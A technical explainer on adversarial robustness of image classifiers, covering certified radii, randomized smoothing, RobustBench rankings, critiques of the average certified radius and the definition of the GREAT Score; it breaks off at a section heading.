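# From per-input robustness certificates to dataset-level scores: averaged guarantees and the GREAT Score

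## Certified radii, attacks and generative models

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this task well but are fragile. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attack, lists an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It lists the same network's accuracy as zero when an attacker may alter each image very slightly. An altered image that causes a wrong label is called an adversarial example.

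### The minimal perturbation and its bounds

A classifier scores every class and returns the one with the highest score. Let an image x be a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let δ be a change to it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define x + δ as an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong, it is still a valid image, and it lies within a stated distance of x.

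Distance here is usually measured with one of two norms. The L2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an L2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. A change can be small in one norm but not in the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of 8/255 to each is tiny in the L-infinity norm but has an L2 length of about 1.74.

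The minimal perturbation of an input is the size, in a chosen norm, of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. A larger value means a more robust answer on that input. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) sets the value to zero if the classifier already gets the input wrong, since no attack is needed.

Nobody can compute this number for a network of realistic size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that deciding whether any harmful change exists within a given distance is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore bound the minimal perturbation from above and below.

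An attack searches for a change to the input that changes the classifier's prediction, and the length of any such change is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. If the attack finds one of length 1.1, the minimal perturbation is at most 1.1. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack looks for the smallest such change by minimising the sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for how far the correct class still leads its strongest rival. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack, searches within a fixed distance of the input. It repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and, whenever a step goes beyond that distance, moves back to the nearest permitted point. If either attack fails, that doesn't prove that no such change exists, because a better search might have found one.

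A certificate for an input is a proof that no change smaller than some radius r alters the model's answer. This r is the input's certified radius, and it is a lower bound on the size of the smallest change that does alter the answer.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a cat, a certificate covers every change up to an L2 length of 0.64, and the CW attack switches the label to dog with a change of length 1.10. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot succeed by any method, but one with a budget of 1.2 can use the change that CW found. At a budget of 0.8, a stronger attack might succeed, or a tighter proof might show that none can.

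### Two kinds of certificate

The simplest certificates divide a confidence margin by a Lipschitz constant. The confidence margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A Lipschitz constant L is the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves, so that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L times d. Let f_c be the score of the correct class and f_k the score of a rival, and let L be a constant that holds for the difference f_c − f_k whichever rival is chosen. For the answer to change, one of these differences must fall to zero. It starts at the margin or above and loses at most L per unit of distance, which gives

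certified radius = (f_c(x) − highest rival score at x) / L.

If the classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.7 and "dog", the runner-up, a score of 0.2, the margin is 0.5. With L = 2, an attacker has to move the image by at least 0.25. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, equates the constant with the largest norm of the function's gradient. Which gradient norm to use depends on how the perturbation is measured. L2 certificates use the gradient's L2 norm, while L-infinity certificates use the sum of its absolute values. For a two-class linear classifier, the decision boundary is flat and the formula gives the exact distance from x to it.

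A margin has to be divided by L to give a distance that reflects robustness. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes both the margin and L ten times larger, but it doesn't change any of the classifier's answers or minimal perturbations.

L is hard to find. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants together is easier, but the product can overstate the exact constant by an arbitrary amount, which makes the certified radius needlessly small. A smaller constant that holds only near x would be enough. Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate such a local constant with a method called CLEVER. They sample points around x, record the size of the gradient at each, and use extreme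 value statistics to extrapolate to the maximum. The true maximum may be higher than the estimate, so Li and colleagues do not count a CLEVER score as a certified radius.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. Starting from any base classifier, Cohen and colleagues define a smoothed one as follows: add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of x, ask the base classifier for a label, and return the label that comes up most often over all possible draws of the noise. Let p_A be the probability of that label. If p_A exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an L2 length below

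R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64, the figure in the cat example. If p_A rises to 0.99 the radius grows to about 1.16, and at p_A = 0.5 it is zero.

Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The proof uses the worst case among all base classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "cat", which is the one whose share of "cat" labels falls the most after the move. This classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ, and reaches one half when ‖δ‖ equals R. Every other such classifier keeps at least that share. The proof does not depend on the network's internals, which is why the method works on large networks. R is also a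 margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. The margin Φ⁻¹(p_A), as a function of the image, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, and dividing it by 1/σ gives R.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the label and 100,000 more to find a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, which is much larger and has a thousand classes. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that sampling this many copies limits the radius to about 3.8σ, even if every copy receives the same label. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network underneath it.

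Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

### AutoAttack, RobustBench and comparing rankings

A weak attack gives a loose upper bound on robustness, and for years many attacks were weak. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model whose raw scores were so large that the gradient PGD relies on vanished for almost every pixel. PGD found few adversarial examples, so the model looked robust. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's answers, made the attack work.

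Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning by the evaluator. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses an error measure that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model mislabel it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Each attack runs on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, and the share of images that the model still labels correctly at the end is its robust accuracy. Croce and Hein ran the sequence on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

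RobustBench ranks models by this number, at a fixed perturbation size for each leaderboard. For CIFAR-10 the sizes are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that have usable gradients, are deterministic and do not run an optimisation during inference. Standard attacks often fail on models without these properties, even when the models are no more robust. The rule excludes randomly smoothed classifiers, even though they have certificates. Croce and colleagues also leave certificates out of the ranking, on the grounds that lower bounds often badly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained for certification.

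As of 2026, the L2 list for CIFAR-10 in RobustBench's downloadable model collection has 21 entries, the newest from June 2024 (the full leaderboard has a few more). The undefended network is last, with a robust accuracy of 0%. The lowest defended model reaches 66.09%. These are the top four:

| Model (RobustBench identifier) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
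| Amini2024MeanSparse_S-WRN-70-16 | 95.51% | 84.33% |
| Wang2023Better_WRN-28-10 | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| Rebuffi2021Fixing_70_16_cutmix_extra | 95.74% | 82.32% |

The L-infinity leaderboard is longer, with 99 entries and a top robust accuracy of 73.71%. The second-place model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but other attacks lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it by the lower figure. Entry 92 is a small network trained for certification. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under attack and certificates prove at least 32.24%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Bounds this tight are rare, and this model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

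Researchers who propose a measure of robustness that needs less computation often check whether it ranks models in the same order as RobustBench. They usually use the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between models. The four models above rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 by robust accuracy, and 2, 3, 4 and 1 by clean accuracy. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 12. For n models without ties, the correlation is 1 minus six times this sum, divided by n(n² − 1). Here that is 1 − 72/60, or −0.2, so clean accuracy is no guide to robustness among these four models. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and rankings that differ only by a swap of two neighbours give 0.8. With so few models a high value is weak evidence, since a random ordering has a 4 in 24 chance of reaching 0.8 or more.

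### Generators

All of these figures come from a fixed set of test photographs. A generative model can supply an unlimited number of new images. Its generator is a function G that turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). The numbers typically come from a standard normal distribution, and each draw gives a new image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step until an image is left.

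To score a classifier on such pictures, an evaluator needs the correct label for each one. A class-conditional generator provides labelled pictures without human labelling. It takes a class label y, such as "truck", as a second input and produces a picture G(z|y), and the evaluator treats y as the correct label. However, y records only what the evaluator requested, and a poor generator may return a picture that is not recognisably a truck.

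### From one input to a whole model

A certificate or a successful attack concerns one image, but a company choosing between two classifiers, an auditor or a regulator needs to know how robust a model is on the inputs it will receive in use. One natural measure is the probability that a randomly chosen input gets the right label and has no adversarial example within a given distance. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, observe that attacks bound this probability from above and certificates bound it from below, but that the gap between these bounds is often substantial. A ranking of models by either bound may not match their ranking by true robustness. They add that researchers have never agreed on which measure represents a model's robustness.

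The evaluator must choose a perturbation size before measuring robust accuracy or certified accuracy, and a model that does well at size 0.5 may do poorly at 1.0. Averaging over many inputs removes that choice and gives a single number in units of distance. The average certified radius is the mean certified radius over a test set, and the GREAT Score is the mean of a confidence-based score over generated images.

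## What is lost when certificates are averaged

A test set of 10,000 images yields 10,000 certified radii for each model. To compare two models, an evaluator has to reduce each list to a number or a curve, and the choice of reduction can change which model ranks higher.

### Four ways to combine certified radii

The most common dataset-level score is certified accuracy at a fixed radius r, written CA(r). *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that abstentions count as failures, like wrong answers. A CA(r) of 60% means that at least 60% of the test inputs are safe from every attack of size r, but it doesn't measure safety against larger attacks.

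Plotting CA(r) for every r gives the certified-accuracy curve. It starts at the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and never rises as r grows. The curve preserves the whole distribution of radii, but not which input has which radius. If the curves of two models cross, neither model is better at every radius.

The average certified radius (ACR) is the area under this curve. An input with radius R counts towards CA(r) for every r from 0 to R and for none beyond, so in a test set of n inputs it adds a strip of length R and height 1/n to the area. Adding up the strips gives the mean of the radii:

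ACR = ∫ CA(r) dr, taken from r = 0 upwards.

Published figures are consistent with this. For one smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracies that fall from 68.7% at radius 0 to 57.6% at 0.25, 45.7% at 0.5, and eventually 4.8% at 1.75. Connecting all their points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.564, close to their reported ACR of 0.562.

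The fourth option is the worst case, the smallest radius over all inputs. On a test set, a single wrong answer makes it zero. Over all possible images, it is zero even for a classifier that makes no mistakes, unless the classifier gives the same answer everywhere. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) points out that any other classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary.

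Suppose model A has a certified radius of 0.5 on every input, and model B has a radius of 1.0 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.9 | 0% | 50% |
| Smallest certified radius | 0.5 | 0 |

A is the better choice against attacks of size 0.5 and B against attacks of size 0.9, but their equal means don't show this. If B's larger radius were 1.02 instead of 1.0, B would rank first by ACR even though half of its inputs would still be unprotected.

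The mean constrains the curve only loosely. If no radius can exceed a cap M, then a mean of m implies a certified accuracy of at least (m − r)/(M − r) at any radius r below m, because inputs that fall short of r contribute less than r each and the others contribute at most M. For a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 and the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image, M is about 1.9. An ACR of 0.76 then guarantees a certified accuracy of only 19% at radius 0.5, while one classifier with this ACR reaches 49.6%. Without a cap, the mean guarantees no certified accuracy at any positive radius, since a few inputs with enormous radii could account for the whole mean.

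Each certified radius is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation of its input, so the mean radius is still a valid lower bound on the mean minimal perturbation over the same inputs. However, it is not a guarantee for any particular input or for any particular share of the inputs.

Researchers still report the mean. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies models that predict a number instead of a class. For its age estimator, more smoothing noise raises the mean certified radius but makes the age estimates less accurate. The setting with the most noise has the best mean radius, and a reader who saw only that radius would not know that accuracy had fallen.

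### The case against the average certified radius

ACR has been commonly used to evaluate methods of training smoothed classifiers since 2020. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it. They first prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR if the evaluator draws enough noisy copies of each image.

The proof is short. With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the data. Let the classifier always return that class. On these images every noisy copy receives the right label, so p_A, the probability of the most likely label under noise, is 1. An evaluator who sees N correct labels out of N can conclude, with confidence 1 − α, only that p_A is at least α^(1/N). The resulting radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). All other images count as zero, which gives

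ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. The individual certificates are correct, since no perturbation changes a constant classifier's answer. But the average has no upper limit, so huge radii on one class can make it high even when the classifier gets every other class wrong.

The constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with N, the number of noisy copies sampled per image, which limits the theorem's practical importance. At the usual N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, each correctly classified image gets a radius of 3.8σ. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a constant classifier would have an ACR of 0.38σ. With σ = 0.25 that is about 0.10, far below the 0.486 that Sun and colleagues report for the simplest real training method. Reaching 0.5 with σ = 1 would take about 24 million copies of each image. But with only two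 equally common classes, the constant classifier's ACR at N = 100,000 is 1.9σ, which is high enough to beat useful models.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a balanced two-class dataset, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. They compare the constant classifier with one that answers correctly on every image, with p_A = 0.9 throughout.

| Noisy copies per image (N) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
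|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice, although neither classifier has changed. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. Its ACR reaches 1.9 at 100,000 copies, while the other classifier's can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28. A ranking by ACR therefore holds only for the number of copies used to compute it, which in practice varies with the task and model size.

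*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes ACR as an integral over the distribution of p_A and derives that an evaluator can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies with little average loss in radius. The loss depends on p_A, however. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the radius by about a third where p_A is 1, from 3.8σ to 2.5σ, but only by about a tenth where p_A is 0.9. A model with many near-certain answers therefore loses more than a model with few, so using fewer copies can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

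Sun and colleagues' second objection applies even when N is fixed. The radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) rises more steeply as p_A approaches 1. Near p_A = 0.5, one percentage point adds about 0.025σ to the radius. The slope is 15 times as large at 0.99 and more than 400 times as large just below 1. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts an image's radius from 2.3 to 3.0. An image that the model never labels correctly under noise would have to reach a p_A of 0.76 to add the same amount to the total. Any improvement that leaves p_A below 0.5 adds nothing. The easiest way to raise ACR may therefore be to increase p_A further on images the model already classifies reliably.

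To find out how much the field relied on ACR, Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods, published at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. Ten adapt the base model and claim the best results to date. Eight of these ten report ACR, and seven base that claim on ACR alone, without achieving higher certified accuracy at every radius.

The trained models show the expected bias. On CIFAR-10, methods with a high ACR give more images a p_A close to 1 than plain training on noisy images does, but they also give more images a p_A close to 0. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy images (those with a p_A above 0.5) and hard images influence a model's parameters at the end of training. Easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones under plain noise training, and 4.28 times under CAT-RS, the existing method with the highest ACR on CIFAR-10.

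They then set out to raise ACR by neglecting hard images on purpose. Their recipe makes three changes to plain noise training. After 60 or 70 passes through the data, it discards every training image whose p_A is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. It repeats the remaining images more often the larger their certified radius. And it replaces the random noise with noise of the same length that an attack has steered towards an error. Depending on the noise level, the recipe throws away 9%, 20% or 42% of the training images. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where it discards 20%:

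| Training method | ACR | CA at radius 0 | CA at 0.25 | CA at 0.5 | CA at 1.0 | CA at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Hard images discarded | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The recipe has the highest ACR of the seven methods tested and the lowest certified accuracy at radii 0 and 0.25. It also has the highest ACR at the other two noise levels, with 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS at σ = 0.25, and 0.844 against 0.815 at σ = 1.0. Only the lead at σ = 1.0 is clear. At the two lower noise levels, the recipe averaged 0.561 and 0.759 over three training runs, effectively a tie with CAT-RS. On ImageNet the recipe did not come first, but it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best method's advantage over plain training. Even a tie shows that neglecting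 hard images can match the ACR gains of several years of research.

Discarding images does less harm than the headline suggests. When Sun and colleagues made only this change at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0 barely moved (81.2% against 81.3%) and rose at every larger radius they list. Using only the steered noise lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%. At σ = 1.0, discarding images alone lowered it from 51.5% to 46.8%. Sun and colleagues also accept that the newer methods are real progress at large radii, and the table supports this. At radius 1.0, CAT-RS certifies 38.5% of images and plain training only 23.7%. Whether that is worth losing six points of accuracy on unperturbed images depends on the use, but a reader who sees only a single ACR can't tell that there is a trade-off.

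Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When everyone certifies with the same N and α, they would report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the noise level separately for each radius. If N or α differs, they would report the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with a large N. Anyone can then use this distribution to calculate the certified accuracy for other settings without running the model again. For example, with σ = 1, N = 100 and α = 0.01, an image needs a p_A of about 0.81 to get a certified radius of 0.5. For their own model, 31.6% of test images reach that p_A, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

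By this standard, one model beats another only if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its images has a p_A of at least p. Often neither model beats the other. For example, plain noise training is best for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, and other methods are best above that. The distribution also exists only for smoothed classifiers, so an evaluator would have to use the certified-accuracy curve to compare one with a network that has a Lipschitz certificate.

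### Variation between samples and between training runs

All of these summaries also depend on which images the evaluator certified. If the images are drawn independently from the inputs the model will receive in use, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that certified accuracy on new inputs is at least the measured value minus √(ln 20 / 2n), where n is the number of images. This margin is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images and 12 points for 100.

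Small samples are tempting because certification is slow. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict certified radii, estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by smoothing takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

The performance guaranteed on unseen inputs can be much lower than the share of sampled inputs that are certified. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies language models against typing errors and random changes to a prompt's format, such as different separators. After a correction that makes Qwen-3-8B more stable, 55.7% of individual prompts could be certified against format changes, but the guaranteed performance on new prompts from the same source was 37.9%. Without the correction, the figures were 9.4% and 2.0%.

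Sampling also affects rankings based on attacks. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images at random, ranked models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and compared the result with the ranking on all 50,000. Over 100 draws, the Spearman correlation was 0.907 ± 0.0256. They take this as evidence that test-set rankings are unstable, which is one of their reasons for using generated images, since an evaluator can produce any number of them. They don't give the number of models with this figure, so it is hard to interpret. With five models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.9, but with fifty, 0.907 would mean widespread disagreement. With 10,000 images, the standard error in each model's robust accuracy is less than half a percentage point, so most of the swaps should involve models that are almost tied.

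Training is another source of variation. A neural network starts from random parameters and processes its training images in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small four-layer network on each of two datasets, changing only the seed. The datasets were MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a set of Mars surface images from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the network had to sort by whether they showed frost. They stopped training once a network reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, on 100 test images per network, with a five-minute limit per image, and counted the images for which it proved that no change of a given L-infinity size alters the network's classification.

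The accuracies of the ten MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified shares at a perturbation size of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the perturbation size. Le and Cao compare these spreads with the largest improvement reported in each of 11 papers on certified robustness. Those improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval.

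Le and Cao also tested whether seeds that do well on one set of images do well on another. They split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the ten networks' results on one half with their results on the other. On MNIST the correlation was between 0.966 and 0.989, so results on one half strongly predicted results on the other. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, so the best seed on one set of images was not reliably the best on the next. The small sample probably explains part of this weakness. With 50 images, chance alone can move a share near one half by about 7 percentage points, and at most perturbation sizes the Mars networks differed by less than that.

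The comparison with the 11 papers is less damaging than it looks. Le and Cao trained their networks without any method that makes certification easier, whereas the papers concern methods designed for certification. They also chose perturbation sizes at which the certified share falls from high to low. On MNIST the average share drops from 81.6% at size 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. Shifting the seeds' curves sideways by about 0.001, a seventh of the perturbation size, would therefore produce a standard deviation of 28.9 points. An advantage of averaging is that a small shift changes the mean radius only slightly, whereas it greatly changes certified accuracy at a single radius if the curve is steep there.

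Sun and colleagues found much less variation when they trained their smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers three times with different seeds. The standard deviation was between 0.0003 and 0.0022 in ACR, and less than half a percentage point in certified accuracy at every radius. Three runs of one method are little evidence, but they suggest that Le and Cao's figures do not carry over to networks trained for certification. Le and Cao's request that papers report the spread across seeds is sensible in either case, though the spread matters less when the gains are large.

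### Measures that change the quantity

Some researchers measure something else instead of combining radii. No useful classifier can have a positive radius everywhere, so Leino and colleagues let the network abstain. They call it globally robust at distance ε if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different answers, not counting abstentions.

To build such a network, they add one more output for abstention. Let c be the class with the highest score on input x, and let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score for class i over the whole input space. The abstention score is

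max over all rivals i of f_i(x) + (K_i + K_c) · ε.

This is the highest score, relative to c, that another class could reach if the input moved by ε in the worst direction. If this score exceeds the score of c, the network abstains. Suppose that "cat" scores 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, and both constants are 1. With ε = 0.2, the abstention score is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the network predicts "cat". With ε = 0.3, it is 0.8, and the network abstains. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever the network makes a prediction, no change to the input of length up to ε would alter the original classifier's prediction. They also prove that a network built this way for ε/2 is globally robust at ε.

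This guarantee holds for every possible input, so it needs no assumption about where the inputs come from. In exchange, the network gives no answer on some inputs. A network that always abstains satisfies the definition, so the guarantee is of little use without knowing how often the network answers, and answers correctly, on realistic data. Leino and colleagues report the share of test inputs that the network answers correctly, which is 63% on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58. This figure is a certified accuracy at a fixed radius, so like any other it depends on the sample and the choice of radius.

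Leino and colleagues prove that a global constant, which holds everywhere, need not certify less than local constants, which hold near particular inputs, even though the global constant is usually larger. For any finite set of points that a classifier can certify with local constants, another classifier gives the same answers on those points and can certify all of them with its global constant. The proof constructs a function that rises at the same rate everywhere with distance from the boundary. It does not show that training will find such a function, and the computed bound on the global constant may still be much larger than the true value.

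The Lipschitz bound may also be too small. Leino and colleagues multiply the norms of the network's layers, estimating each norm with the power method, an iterative procedure that approaches the true value from below. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) rejects this calculation because it is not guaranteed to be sound, and replaces it with a computer-verified one. The same paper describes the Lipschitz bounds as a global measure of a network's robustness. Their use for comparing networks is doubtful, because rescaling a network's scores changes the bounds but not its robustness.

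Tower robustness, which Mu and Lim propose, replaces the worst case with a probability. It is the probability that the model correctly classifies a point drawn at random from the neighbourhood of size ε around an input drawn at random from the data. Certified accuracy at ε is a lower bound on tower robustness, because a correct and certified input has no errors in its neighbourhood. The two values can differ greatly. If 1% of the neighbourhood of every input is misclassified, tower robustness is 99% and certified accuracy is zero.

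Mu and Lim bound the probability by sampling. For each test input they draw random neighbours and run an exact binomial test of whether the share of errors is at most κ, with an error rate of α for the test. If P is the probability that an input passes, then tower robustness lies between

(1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α) and 1 − κ + κP/(1 − α).

With κ = α = 0.01 and P = 0.95, the bounds are 92.1% and 99.96%. Smaller κ and α can tighten the lower bound but require more samples. P is estimated from a finite test set, so the uncertainty from sampling inputs remains.

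On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, a model trained to withstand most random perturbations had the highest lower bound of six models, at just over 90.6%. A model trained against PGD attacks came second, at slightly above 80%. A model trained for deterministic certification, the only one of the six designed to give a worst-case guarantee, had one of the lowest bounds. Tower robustness suits sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody chose, but it does not protect against an attacker, who can search the neighbourhood and needs to find only one bad point.

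Choosing neighbours uniformly is also an assumption, since real disturbances follow some other distribution that the evaluator rarely knows. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers a set of permitted noise distributions, all confined to perturbations of a given size. For each input, it takes the lowest probability of a correct answer over that set, then averages these values over the data. The result can be no higher than the average probability under any single distribution in the set, and no lower than the share of inputs without adversarial examples. It becomes more conservative as the set grows. If the set contains every distribution, the result equals that share, because for any input with an adversarial example, one of the distributions puts all its weight on that example.

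Wang and colleagues searched for the worst noise distribution by training a mixture of Gaussians to cause errors. They tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network, ResNet18, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 16/255, and counted only images that it classified correctly without noise. Its accuracy on these images was 97.21% under uniform noise, 76.29% under the learned noise, and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

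The middle figure is an estimate, not a guarantee. A bad distribution found by search gives only an upper bound on the minimum, just as a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. Wang and colleagues' results show that the search can fail to find the minimum. They let the noise depend on both the image and the label, on one of them, or on neither. Noise that may depend on both includes label-only noise as a special case, so its minimum cannot be higher. Yet with seven Gaussian components, the search reached 64.88% with label-only noise and 76.27% with noise that depended on both. The second estimate is therefore at least 11 points too high, and the 76.29% comes from this same setting.

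## How the GREAT Score is defined and computed

The GREAT Score is also an average, but over images from a generator instead of a fixed test set. Li and colleagues start from the quantity they would like to know, which they call the true global robustness of a classifier f:

Ω(f) = E[Δ_min(x)], with x drawn from the data distribution P.

Here Δ_min(x) is the minimal perturbation of x in the L2 norm, and E is the expectation, the average over all images weighted by how often they occur.

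Nobody can compute Ω, because researchers have only samples from the distribution P, and finding the minimal perturbation of even one image is infeasible for a realistic network. Li and colleagues therefore make three substitutions.

| Quantity in the definition | Replacement | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of real images | Images from a generator | The images may differ from those the classifier meets in use |
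| Minimal perturbation of an image | Local score, based on the classifier's confidence | The score may be larger than the minimal perturbation |
| Expectation over all images | Mean over a sample, usually of 500 images | The sample may be unrepresentative |

Drawing more images reduces only the sampling error. Li and colleagues present the expected score as a lower bound on true global robustness for the generator's images. It would be one if the local score never exceeded the minimal perturbation.

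### The local score

Let c be the correct class of image x, and let the classifier give every class a score between 0 and 1. The local score is

g(x) = √(π/2) · max(f_c(x) − highest rival score at x, 0).

The difference is the confidence margin. When the classifier gets the image wrong, the margin is negative and the formula sets it to zero, because the minimal perturbation is also zero. The margin cannot exceed 1, so the local score lies between 0 and √(π/2), or about 1.253.

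Multiplying by √(π/2) is the same as dividing by √(2/π), which is about 0.80. The local score therefore has the form of a Lipschitz certificate, a margin divided by L, with L fixed at that value for every classifier and every image. No image can score above 1.253, even if changing the classifier's answer would take a much larger perturbation.

### The algorithm

The evaluator needs a classifier, a class-conditional generator and a number of images n. The procedure is as follows:

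1. Choose a class y at random, with equal probability for each class.
2. Draw a latent code z from a standard normal distribution.
3. Generate the image G(z|y).
4. Run the classifier on the image and read its score for each class.
5. Record the local score, treating y as the correct class.
6. After n images, take the mean of the recorded scores.

Here are three invented images:

| Requested class | Score for that class | Highest rival score | Margin | Local score |
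|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.90 | 0.40 (automobile) | 0.50 | 0.627 |
| Cat | 0.55 | 0.70 (dog) | −0.15 | 0 |
| Ship | 0.80 | 0.70 (airplane) | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The GREAT Score for this sample is (0.627 + 0 + 0.125)/3, or 0.251. The cat image would count as zero even if the classifier had given "dog" a score of 0.99, because every misclassified image counts as zero regardless of the size of the error. It would also count as zero if the generator had mistakenly produced a dog instead of a cat and the classifier had correctly labelled it "dog".

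### The output layer and the temperature

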